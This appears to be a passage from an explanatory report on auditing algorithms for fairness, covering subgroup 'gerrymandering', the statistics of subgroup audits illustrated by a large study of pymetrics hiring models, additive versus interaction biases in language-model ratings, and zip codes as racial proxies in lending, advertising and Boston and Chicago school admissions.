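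Gerrymandering can also happen by accident. Suppose a developer sets a training program to equalise selection rates by race and by sex. The program searches for the changes that reduce accuracy the least. If it can reach both targets by accepting more White women and Black men who are close to the threshold, its targets don't require it to accept any more Black women.

Kearns and colleagues looked for such accidents in four datasets, covering crime in communities, bar exam results, adults' incomes and students' grades. They trained models to equalise false positive rates on single attributes, then searched for subgroups with large gaps. On three datasets, these models had clearly larger subgroup gaps than models trained to be fair to subgroups. In the student data, reducing gaps on single attributes had no consistent effect on subgroup gaps.

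The exception was the bar exam data, where equalising single attributes came close to equalising subgroups as well. A developer can't predict from the number of protected attributes whether a subgroup check is necessary, because the bar exam data had four, while the income data had only three and still showed a large difference.

These gaps can be large. Before any correction, the worst product the auditor found in the crime data was 0.026, equivalent to a gap of 26 percentage points for a subgroup with a tenth of the population. However, the researchers measured every gap on the training data, so some gaps could be flukes, especially in the student data, which covered only 396 people.

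A high error rate for one combination is not always gerrymandering. The programs tested in *Gender Shades* made more errors on women than on men within each skin-tone group, so a check by sex alone would have found a disparity, although it would have understated the problem for darker-skinned women.

### Explanations that are less reliable for one subgroup

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to explanations. Lenders and courts can use software that scores how much each feature contributed to a decision. If a tiny change in someone's file produces a very different explanation, that person can't rely on the explanation to challenge the decision or improve their chances next time.

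*MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) measures how stable a model's explanations are by making small random changes to a person's data and comparing the explanations before and after. A perfectly stable explanation scores 1. It then compares the average scores of subgroups such as Black women, giving most weight to comparisons that involve the subgroups with the least stable explanations. In data on reoffending, a standard neural network's explanations scored 0.73 for one of four combinations of race and sex, and between 0.85 and 0.88 for the other three.

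This result is not an example of gerrymandering, although Popoola and Sheppard present their measure as a defence against it. Both subgroups with one value of a single attribute scored lower than both subgroups with the other value, so a comparison on that attribute alone would also have found a gap. It is still unknown how often explanations are equally stable for each race and each sex but not for their combinations.

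The measure can also understate real gaps in small subgroups, because it moves their scores towards the average for everyone to reduce noise. A subgroup's own data get a weight of n/(n + λ), where n is the number of people in the subgroup and λ is a constant. If λ is 50, the measure halves the gap for a subgroup of 50 people, whether or not the gap is noise.

Stability is also only part of what makes an explanation fair. Popoola and Sheppard begin with two approved applicants, a White man whom the model judges on income and credit history, and a Black woman whom it judges on zip code and debt. Both explanations could be perfectly stable, and the measure would then show no problem. In their survey, they also report that developers can manipulate common explanation software to hide discrimination, so checking that explanations are stable cannot replace comparing the decisions themselves.

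## Running a subgroup audit on a system in use

Many systems already make decisions about millions of people, and an auditor can judge them by those decisions. A subgroup audit has six steps:

1. Obtain the decisions and the group data. Each record should give the date, the score, the decision, the version of the model and the person's protected attributes. Count the records that lack an attribute.
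2. Fix the unit of analysis, meaning the set of decisions to compare. For hiring software this could be one position, one employer or everything the vendor screened.
3. List the subgroups, and the smallest number of people worth testing, before looking at any results.
4. Compute each subgroup's selection rate or error rate and its gap from a comparison rate.
5. Correct for the number of tests, because some subgroups will look badly treated by chance.
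6. Confirm the remaining gaps on data that played no part in finding them.

The second step is easy to overlook, but it can reverse the result.

### One vendor, 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,197,168 job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random players. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The other 42% were unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

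The games did not ask for anyone's race or sex, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Its own published analysis, which pooled all positions, had found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data, then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, where

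z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the most selected group, s₂ and n₂ are the same figures for the group of interest, and p is the combined selection rate of the two groups. Suppose a model recommends 60% of 200 White applicants and 45% of 80 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.28, so this counts as adverse impact. With the same rates but only 40 Black applicants, z is 1.75, so it would not count as adverse impact.

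| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 58.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Positions tested | 877 | 748 | 883 | 772 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 17 | 46 | 75 | 136 |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected for many tests | 4 | 6 | 47 | 82 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions (corrected) | 0.8% | 1.6% | 14.7% | 25.9% |

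The study's headline figure of 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, not of all 1,746 positions. Those 82 positions attracted many applicants, so they received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, describes the 25.9% as a share of applicants, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions.

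### How pooling hides a gap, or creates one

Stanford HAI illustrates the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for finance. Across both jobs, the selection rate is 50% for each group, but the impact ratio in finance is 0.6. The arithmetic is the same as in fairness gerrymandering, with the job in place of a second protected attribute.

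In the pymetrics data, dilution seems to have mattered more than this kind of cancelling out. Only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants after correction. Most positions had smaller gaps, or too few applicants to tell, and they outweighed the 82 with adverse impact on Black applicants.

Pooling data across positions can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single position. Suppose one employer's model recommends 80% of applicants of every race and another's recommends 20%. If 80 of 100 White applicants choose the first employer, 80 of 100 Black applicants choose the second, and the rest of each group choose the other employer, the pooled rates are 68% for White applicants and 32% for Black applicants. An auditor should therefore compute the rates for each position before reporting a total.

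BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), written to meet New York City's bias-audit law, covers the same vendor's decisions in 2022. The vendor calculated pooled selection rates, and BABL AI reviewed and passed the work. The lowest reported impact ratio for any combination of race and sex was 0.87, for Asian women. The tables omit ratios for combinations with less than 2% of applicants and do not use them as the comparison group. This rule excluded Native American women, who had the highest selection rate, 66.7%. If they had been the comparison group, the ratios for Asian women, Asian men and Black men would all have been just below 0.8. The 729 Native American women were enough for a reliable comparison, so a minimum number of people would have been a better cutoff than a percentage.

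The tables also contradict each other. One lists 197,821 men, but the men in the table of combinations add up to 237,416, so somebody may have swapped the labels for men and women. An auditor should first check that the subgroup counts add up to the totals, which is quick to do.

### Missing race data and lost recommendations

About 60% of the applicants in the hiring study had no race on record, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing values, and tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect that this made them undercount the people and positions affected. An undercount of people is very likely, but the effect on the impact ratios is less certain, because applicants who report their race may do better or worse than others in the same group.

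The researchers also estimated how many recommendations the affected groups lost. If, in each position with adverse impact, the affected group had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have received a recommendation. These figures may be somewhat high for the applications they cover, because the highest of several selection rates is often partly luck, and a position is more likely to count as having adverse impact if chance has widened its gap. But the figures exclude people who did not report their race, so the true total could still be larger.

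An applicant who loses a recommendation may still get the job. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the work or how accurate the models were. The study therefore shows gaps that employers ought to justify, but it does not show whether employers could justify them.

When the audit grouped applicants by both race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group. These shares are higher than the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, but the comparison is stricter because each combination of race and sex is measured against the most selected combination, which usually has a higher selection rate than the most selected race. The pooled selection rates were 53.0% for Black women and 52.0% for Black men. Only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women.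 Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the disparities followed race in much the same way for both sexes.

### The same people rejected repeatedly

The study's other main finding is that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce. Comparing groups cannot reveal this, because it concerns individuals. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If every decision were an independent draw at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the share would be about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, were not recommended for any, when independent draws would give almost none. Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than expected when they used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate.

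One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a second application was not a fresh assessment. Also, 42 models served more than one employer, although few people were assessed by the same model at two companies.

To test whether this pattern was specific to firms sharing a vendor, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Repeated rejections in that experiment were as common as independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ, and a poorly qualified person could be rejected by ten recruiters deciding independently. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the original pattern came from sharing a vendor.

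At the researchers' request, pymetrics also ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants and returned results for 939 of them. At least 52 models recommended each person. But people who applied to the kinds of jobs that similar applicants chose would need 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

### How many people a subgroup needs

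Suppose a system selects 50% of all applicants but 40% of one subgroup. The auditor knows the overall rate exactly but estimates the subgroup's rate from a sample of n people. That estimate varies by chance, so at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor reports a gap only if the estimate differs from 50% by more than 1.96 × √(0.25/n).

| People in the subgroup | Smallest gap the auditor would report | Chance of detecting the true ten-point gap |
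|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 points | 29% |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 52% |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 81% |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 98% |

Statisticians usually aim for an 80% chance of detection, known as 80% power. The number of people required is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6))² / 0.1² ≈ 194,

or about 200. A 20-point gap needs only about 47 people, but a five-point gap needs about 780. If the auditor compares two subgroups with each other, so that both rates are uncertain, a ten-point gap needs nearly 400 people in each.

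The number of records an audit needs quickly becomes impractical for rare combinations of attributes. To find 200 members of a subgroup, the auditor needs records of about 10,000 applicants if the subgroup makes up 2% of them, and about 200,000 if it makes up 0.1%.

The average position in the hiring study received 2,404 applications, of which fewer than 90 came from people who reported that they were Black, and about 39 from Black women. Under the assumptions above, an auditor could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 15 points for Black applicants and 22 points for Black women. Many of the 690 tested positions with no finding for Black applicants may have had too few of them to detect a gap.

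If a subgroup is too small to test, an auditor can collect decisions over a longer period or combine positions that use the same model. The 1,746 positions in the study used only 555 models, so combining them would roughly triple the average number of applications in each test, though it would mix different pools of applicants. If the subgroup is still too small, the auditor should publish a range for the selection rate instead of reporting that the system passed. For example, a selection rate of 40% among 40 people is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 55%.

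### Correcting for hundreds of tests

An auditor who tests 1,000 fairly treated subgroups at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but makes real gaps harder to find. With 100 subgroups, detecting a ten-point gap would take about 460 people in each subgroup, instead of 200 without the correction.

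Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to 5%. The auditor first computes a p-value for each subgroup, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor then ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the p-value in place k is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the first k subgroups in the ranking.

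| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without correction, the auditor would report four of these five subgroups. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor would report only the first. In the hiring study, the correction reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. A regulator deciding where to investigate can use the longer, uncorrected list because some false alarms are tolerable at that stage, but an auditor who publicly accuses an employer should rely on the shorter one.

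For the final check, the auditor can use later decisions or a random half of the records, set aside at the start. Only the reported subgroups need testing again, so the second correction for multiple testing is milder. The gaps in these subgroups will usually shrink, because some were reported partly by chance.

### When two biases only add up

An auditor can find a real gap and still misdescribe it, for example by treating two ordinary biases as a special harm to a combination of groups. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that rates how anxious and depressed a described person is. Compared with a Hindu man, the model rates a woman 3 points higher for anxiety and a Muslim 4 points higher for depression. If a Muslim woman gets both increases, her distance from the Hindu man is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, which is larger than either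 increase alone even though the model has added nothing for the combination.

Auditors usually call a combination of attributes intersectional if it is further from the reference than either attribute alone. They would therefore report the Muslim woman, who is 5 points from the reference when the larger single-attribute distance is 4, even though the two separate effects fully explain her ratings. If the model instead gave her 3.9 extra points for anxiety and 5.2 for depression, she would be √(0.9² + 1.2²) = 1.5 points from the sum of the separate effects, a remainder statisticians call an interaction.

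The usual criterion can also miss an interaction. Suppose being a woman raises the anxiety rating by 3 points and being Muslim lowers it by 4, so the expected total for a Muslim woman is −1. If the model gives her −2.5, the interaction is 1.5 points, but her rating is still closer to the reference than a Muslim man's, which is −4.

Rahul and colleagues therefore use an additive baseline. They fit a regression with a separate effect for each value of each attribute but none for combinations of attributes, then measure how far each subgroup's average ratings are from the prediction. To see how large these gaps could be by chance, they randomly reverse the sign of each person's difference from the prediction, refit the regression and repeat this 2,000 times. The reversals preserve the effects of single attributes but cancel any interaction.

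Researchers tested the usual criterion and an additive baseline on 150 synthetic datasets, each with 738 subgroups and no interactions. The usual criterion flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset, all of them false alarms, while the additive baseline flagged 0.09. Most of those false alarms came from the usual criterion's significance test, which checks only whether identity matters at all. With a better test, the usual criterion flagged 0.03 subgroups per dataset. But in datasets with planted interactions, it then found only 32% of them, compared with 84% for the additive baseline.

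The figure of 0.09 applies to ratings that can take any value. When the researchers rounded the ratings to whole numbers, as on a questionnaire, the additive method flagged at least one subgroup in 20% of the datasets that had no planted interactions.

The researchers then asked 13 open language models to rate 10,000 invented Indian people with different combinations of gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. On nine summary scores, such as anxiety, the additive method flagged about 22 of the 738 subgroups per model, or 3.0%, and the usual criterion flagged 52. Only about nine were on both lists. On individual questionnaire answers, the additive method flagged 7.5%.

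Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation accounted for a third of the flags on the summary scores. The effects were small. A typical model gave queer transgender people 0.28 fewer points on a 21-point anxiety scale than expected from the two labels separately. When the researchers repeated the test on five models with new invented people, only about half of all the flagged subgroups were flagged again. The new sample was half as large, so some of the others may have been real.

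Many combinations of caste and class had too few people to test. For these, Rahul and colleagues wrote sets of four descriptions, identical except for the caste and class labels (such as Brahmin or Dalit, and rich or poor). They found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. Anyone who can query a model can test a rare combination this way without finding 200 real people. However, the test measures how the model responds to labels, not what happens to actual applicants.

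### Added biases still do harm

Two biases harm the people subject to both, even if their effects only add up. Suppose a hiring model selects 50% of White men, 40% of White women, 38% of Black men and 28% of Black women. Compared with White men, the selection rate is 10 points lower for White women and 12 points lower for Black men. Adding these gaps predicts a rate of 28% for Black women, which matches their actual rate. There is no interaction, but their impact ratio relative to White men is 0.56.

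The plain gap shows whether Black women fare worse. The additive baseline shows whether any of that gap remains after accounting for the separate effects of race and sex. Rahul and colleagues accept that their test does not measure harm, so an auditor should not use it to dismiss a gap.

The additive test is still useful for choosing a repair. In this example, removing the separate effects of race and sex would raise Black women's selection rate to 50%. That repair would not work in the earlier example, where the model accepts only Black men and White women, because the whole gap for Black women comes from the interaction between race and sex.

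Whether two biases add up also depends on the scale. White women are selected at 80% of White men's rate, and Black men at 76%. Multiplying these ratios predicts that Black women will be selected at 60.8% of White men's rate, which is 30.4%. Their actual rate is 28%, so on this scale they face a small extra disadvantage. An auditor should choose the scale before testing.

### Who can run an audit

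Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that discrimination is easier to prove against an algorithm than against a human manager. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and a tester can rerun it with altered inputs. But they say the people it rejects do not have the data they need to prove discrimination.

The hiring study depended on the cooperation of the vendor, pymetrics. Under their agreement, pymetrics could not veto the findings, but the researchers could not share the data without the company's consent, and their access ended in December 2025. Other researchers therefore cannot check the results without a new agreement. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Bommasani and colleagues worry that their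 findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

Employers are in a better position. Interviewed by Smith for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani advises them to ask vendors for each model's results separately before buying. Bana, a co-author, suggests letting a random group of applicants bypass the algorithm to see how they fare. This would also supply the evidence on applicants' quality that the study lacked.

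Outsiders who can query a system may still have too few queries or too little data, so some researchers propose that auditors work together. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) considers several auditors who each check one attribute. If they share their results, a single query about a Black woman can serve both the race audit and the sex audit. Sharing answers afterwards generally made the estimates more accurate, but planning the queries together in detail often made them less accurate as the number of auditors grew. One likely reason is that a joint plan spreads queries over every combination of attributes, including rare ones that hardly affect the average for a single attribute. Those queries could be the most useful to an auditor studying combinations.

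Hospitals and employers often cannot share their records, but they can share counts. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 auditors of a language model. The model marked 20.8% of comments mentioning Christians and 43.6% of those mentioning Muslims as toxic. When the auditors held very different sets of comments, many wrongly found that the model marked comments mentioning Christians as toxic more often. Adding up all the auditors' counts before calculating the rates gave the correct gap, but averaging their separate estimates was unreliable. A dishonest participant can still distort the total with invented counts.

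Adding up counts works for a single model that serves one population. If the records come from different jobs, the pooled total could hide adverse impact in particular positions. Employers who collaborate should therefore share separate counts for each position and subgroup.

Outside auditors also may not know who uses a system, so their test cases can be unrepresentative. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the company helps the auditor make an accurate estimate while protecting its users' privacy. Like the hiring study, this scheme requires a company willing to cooperate.

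## Zip codes as stand-ins for race and as fairness rules

Many organisations never record anyone's race, but nearly all of them know where people live, and in the United States an address is often good evidence of race. A lender's model can therefore disadvantage Black applicants by relying on zip codes, while a school district can use zip codes to admit more Black pupils without asking about race.

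### How an address came to reveal race

Redlining means denying mortgages, insurance or other financial services to people in certain neighbourhoods because of the residents' race. The name comes from 1930s maps on which a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, marked in red the neighbourhoods it considered riskiest, including nearly all Black neighbourhoods. The Federal Housing Administration refused to insure mortgages in many of the same places, while clauses in property deeds barred Black families from buying homes elsewhere.

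Congress outlawed racial discrimination in housing in 1968, but racial disparities in housing persist. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite research showing that houses in mostly White neighbourhoods cost significantly more than similar houses in mostly Black ones, which makes it harder for Black owners to move. They also cite a finding that Black families earning at least $100,000 a year tend to live in neighbourhoods as disadvantaged as those of White families earning $30,000 or less. A lender that judged these Black families by zip code would underrate many of them.

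How much a zip code reveals about a resident's race or ethnicity depends on the place. In Philadelphia's 19132, about 95% of residents are Black or Hispanic, according to Hardiman's (2026) court opinion in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*, so a guess that a resident there is Black or Hispanic will usually be right. In 19135, about 45% of residents are Black or Hispanic and 45% are White, so the same guess is wrong more often than right.

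### Why race survives its deletion

A lender that deletes race and zip code from its files may still be able to infer race from the rest. Suppose half of its applicants are Black and half are White, and the files contain three other facts, such as shopping at a certain store, that are each twice as common among Black applicants as among White ones. If the facts are otherwise unrelated, the odds that an applicant with all three is Black are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. If the lender had kept the zip code, and three-quarters of the applicants from this person's zip code were Black, the odds would be 24 to 1, or 96%. Deleting the zip code makes little difference for this applicant, but it matters more for people whose other facts give conflicting evidence about race.

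Race can affect the model's decisions even if the model never infers anyone's race, because the model gives weight to each fact that helps predict default. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a model will almost inevitably use substitutes for race if race helps predict an outcome and no permitted information captures the reason more directly. If developers remove the obvious substitutes, the model uses less obvious ones. Legal research cited in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* suggests that some of these, such as online purchases or membership of a digital group, may track race more closely than zip code does.

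### Estimating race from a name and an address

Auditors sometimes recover race deliberately, because they can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. The usual method in US lending, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each race gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. The method assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. It also works less well for people who take a spouse's surname, so it could be less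 accurate for married women than for men.

Wrong guesses about race can hide a real disparity. Suppose a lender approves 40% of 500 Black applicants and 60% of 500 White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. An auditor's software misclassifies a quarter of each group as the other, and its errors are unrelated to who got a loan.

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Approved | Selection rate |
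|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 375 | 125 | 150 + 75 = 225 | 45% |
| Labelled White | 125 | 375 | 50 + 225 = 275 | 55% |

The measured gap is 10 percentage points when the true gap is 20, and the measured impact ratio rises to 0.82, so a lender that fails the four-fifths test would appear to pass it.

Errors that depend on where people live can instead exaggerate a disparity. Suppose half of the Black applicants live in a mostly Black area, where the lender approves 30% of them, and half live in mixed areas, where it approves 50%. The software labels only the first half as Black and everyone else as White. The measured approval rates are then 30% for applicants labelled Black and 57% for those labelled White, a gap of 27 points.

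Chen, Kallus and colleagues studied this problem in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), using public data on mortgage applications. When they assigned each person a single race once the estimated probability passed a cut-off, they generally overstated the disparity, and the size of the error depended heavily on the cut-off. When they instead counted each person in proportion to the probabilities, so that the applicant above would count as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a White one, they tended to understate the disparity. An auditor who has to estimate race should therefore report both results and check them on any applicants who stated their race. The alternative is to leave out applicants with no race on record, as Bommasani and colleagues did in their hiring study.

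### When is a zip code a proxy for race?

If a proxy is any permitted information that reveals something about a protected attribute, almost everything in a file is a proxy to some degree. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag nearly any feature as a proxy. The strength of a correlation also depends on which population the auditor examines. In one of Tschantz's examples, a feature is uncorrelated with a protected attribute worldwide and in Georgia, but strongly correlated with it in the United States and in Atlanta.

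Tschantz therefore breaks proxy discrimination into parts. A feature may be able to reveal race, a model may use that feature, and the model's decisions may differ by race. All three can be true even if a different feature causes the disparity. The case for calling the result proxy discrimination is stronger if using the feature causes the disparity, and stronger still if the model uses the feature because it reveals race. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct.

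Prince and Schwarcz focus on why the feature is useful. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two zip codes, North and South. The table shows two possible explanations for the same overall repayment rates.

| | North (80 White, 20 Black) | South (20 White, 80 Black) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's repayment rate | 86% | 74% |
| Explanation 1: White applicants | 90% | 90% |
| Explanation 1: Black applicants | 70% | 70% |
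| Explanation 2: White applicants | 86% | 74% |
| Explanation 2: Black applicants | 86% | 74% |

Under the first explanation, zip code predicts repayment only because it reveals race. A lender that already knew an applicant's race would learn nothing more about repayment from the address, so Prince and Schwarcz would call zip code a proxy. Under the second, repayment depends on the place and race adds nothing to the prediction, so they would not call it a proxy. But under either explanation, a lender that refused everyone in South would turn away 80 of its 100 Black applicants and 20 of its 100 White applicants.

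Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, objects that this test misses the most familiar example, zip codes. They predict repayment largely because they also reflect income and wealth, so they would still be useful to a lender that knew everyone's race. The objection depends partly on Hellman's reading that a feature must predict the outcome only through its link with the protected trait, whereas Prince and Schwarcz write "at least in part". On this weaker wording, a zip code could count as a proxy if some of its usefulness came from race and the lender's other data could not explain that part.

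Under a historical definition, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains its link with the protected group. Under an intentional definition, which US constitutional law follows, somebody must have chosen the feature in order to select by race or sex. In the leading case, from 1979, the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs. Nearly all veterans were men, but the court held that the law discriminated by sex only if legislators had adopted it "because of" its effect on women.

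| Example | Useful because it reveals the protected trait | Link comes from past discrimination | Chosen in order to select by the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank avoids Black customers by refusing Black neighbourhoods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model learns that zip code predicts default | No, as Hellman reads the test | Yes | No |
| A life insurer's model charges more to members of a support group for a genetic disease | Yes | Probably not | No |

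Hellman thinks people really use the word in all of these ways. For her, the important question is whether to judge a decision based on the feature as strictly as one based on the protected trait itself, and her answer depends on what the decision expresses. Marking down graduates of a women's college, as Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool did, expresses much the same thing as marking down women, so she would treat the two alike. Refusing loans by zip code is a less clear case, but the well-known history of redlining makes zip code a plausible proxy for race. She does not consider it a proxy when a university gives extra credit to students whose parents did not go to college, even if it does so to admit more Black students.

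This explains why people judge such cases differently, but people will disagree about what a decision expresses, and an auditor can't measure it. Auditors can instead test how much a feature changes each group's selection rate, and whether it still improves predictions once the model has better information, such as income. If using zip codes widens the gap between groups' selection rates and adds little accuracy, the lender has no good reason to keep them, whichever definition is used.

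### What a ban on zip codes achieves

Banning zip codes is the simplest response. In 2017 ProPublica reported that car insurers charged drivers in minority neighbourhoods more than drivers with similar risks in mostly White ones. According to Saxena and colleagues, Illinois state senator Jacqueline Collins then proposed a ban on using zip codes to set insurance quotes, but it did not pass. In 2023 another legislator, Will Guzzardi, introduced a bill to ban the use of zip codes and other facts unrelated to driving.

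A ban on using zip codes also removes information about risk. Suppose two zip codes have equal numbers of drivers, and claims cost an average of $600 per driver in one and $1,000 in the other because of traffic and theft. An insurer that can't use zip codes has to charge everyone about $800. Drivers in the costlier area save $200, while drivers in the other area, including poor drivers, pay $200 more. ProPublica objected to price differences that risk did not justify. A regulator could address those more precisely by requiring price differences to match differences in claims.

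Advertising provides the best evidence of what a model does without zip codes. In 2019 Facebook settled several discrimination lawsuits and agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from choosing their audience by age, sex or zip code. For these advertisers, it also modified a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, so that it ignored age, sex, zip code and several other profile details. Other advertisers could keep using the original tool.

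Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues compared the two versions in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022). They gave both the same lists of people, skewed towards one sex, age group or race, and examined the resulting audiences. The modified version's audiences were nearly as skewed by sex and age as the original's. The researchers also found racial skew, although they had less direct evidence of users' race. The result supports Prince and Schwarcz's prediction, since Facebook had removed much more than the zip code and the tool still used substitutes. Facebook retired the modified tool after a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department.

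### Reserving school places by neighbourhood

School districts have also used the link between address and race to try to make admissions fairer. Boston's three selective public schools, known as exam schools, used to admit pupils from across the city by grades and an entrance exam. The pandemic made the exam impractical, so for 2021 the city gave 20% of the places to the pupils with the highest grades citywide. It divided the other 80% among zip codes in proportion to the number of school-age children in each, and gave them to the pupils with the highest grades there. If there were 1,000 places, a zip code with 5% of the city's school-age children would get 0.05 × 800 = 40. The city assigned these places to zip codes in turn, starting with the one where family incomes were lowest, so the pupils with the highest grades there had first choice of school.

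White pupils' share of offers fell from 40% to 31% and Asian pupils' from 21% to 18%, while Black and Latino pupils' shares rose. Boston then replaced zip codes with tiers of census tracts, which have about 4,000 people each and are usually much smaller than zip codes. A child competes only with others whose tracts have a similar social and economic profile. This plan, which had eight tiers at first, also raised the share of Black and Latino pupils and reduced the share of White and Asian American pupils, according to The Boston Globe.

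Chicago has a similar system. It sorts census tracts into four tiers using measures such as income and adults' education. Its selective high schools give 30% of their places to the highest scorers citywide and divide the rest equally among the tiers, so each tier gets 17.5%. Each tier's places go to its highest scorers.

Ellison and Pathak (2021) measured how much this system loses by not considering race. They compared the fall in entrance scores under the tiers with the fall under a plan that considered race directly and admitted as many minority pupils. At the two most selective schools, the plan that considered race would have avoided about three-quarters of the fall. If the tiers lowered the average score by 12 points, for example, that plan would have lowered it by about 3. They also found that the tiers were less effective than racial quotas at admitting pupils from low-income families,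 even though the city had based the tiers on economic disadvantage.

A pupil with a slightly lower entrance score may gain more from a good school, so lower scores are not necessarily a loss to education. The comparison also uses a plan that Chicago could not lawfully adopt, so it estimates the efficiency lost to the legal restriction but does not show that Chicago overlooked a better option. Some of the other race-neutral plans that Ellison and Pathak examined were more efficient than the city's, so the design of the tiers matters too.

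### The pupils an area rule gets wrong

Suppose two school districts have 1,000 pupils each, and 30% of pupils are poor in the first and 70% in the second. A selective school wants to help poor pupils, so it gives a bonus to everyone from the second district.

| | Poor | Not poor |
|---|---|---|
| Second district, bonus | 700 | 300 |
| First district, no bonus | 300 | 700 |

The bonus reaches 700 poor pupils, misses 300 and goes to 300 who are not poor, so it misclassifies 600 of the 2,000 pupils. A bonus given to 1,000 pupils at random would reach about 500 poor pupils, so using the district reaches about 200 more. This gain shrinks as the districts become less segregated. If 45% of pupils were poor in one district and 55% in the other, the gain would be only about 50.

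The reserved places may go to fewer poor pupils than the bonus does. Suppose the school reserves 100 places for the second district and awards them by grades. If 60 of the 100 pupils with the best grades are among the 300 better-off pupils, most of the places will go to pupils who are not poor. Something like this may have happened in Chicago, where the highest scorers in each tier get the places.

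The results also depend on where the boundaries are drawn, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose the two districts consist of four neighbourhoods with 500 pupils each, of whom 10%, 50%, 50% and 90% are poor. Joining the first two neighbourhoods, and the last two, gives the original districts, with 300 and 700 poor pupils. Joining the first with the last, and the middle two, gives two districts with 500 poor pupils each, and a bonus for either would do no better than chance at reaching poor pupils. Using smaller areas helps to avoid this, which is a reason to prefer census tracts to zip codes, as Boston now does. In this example, a bonus for the poorest neighbourhood alone would reach 450 poor pupils and only 50 others, although it would miss the 550 poor pupils elsewhere.

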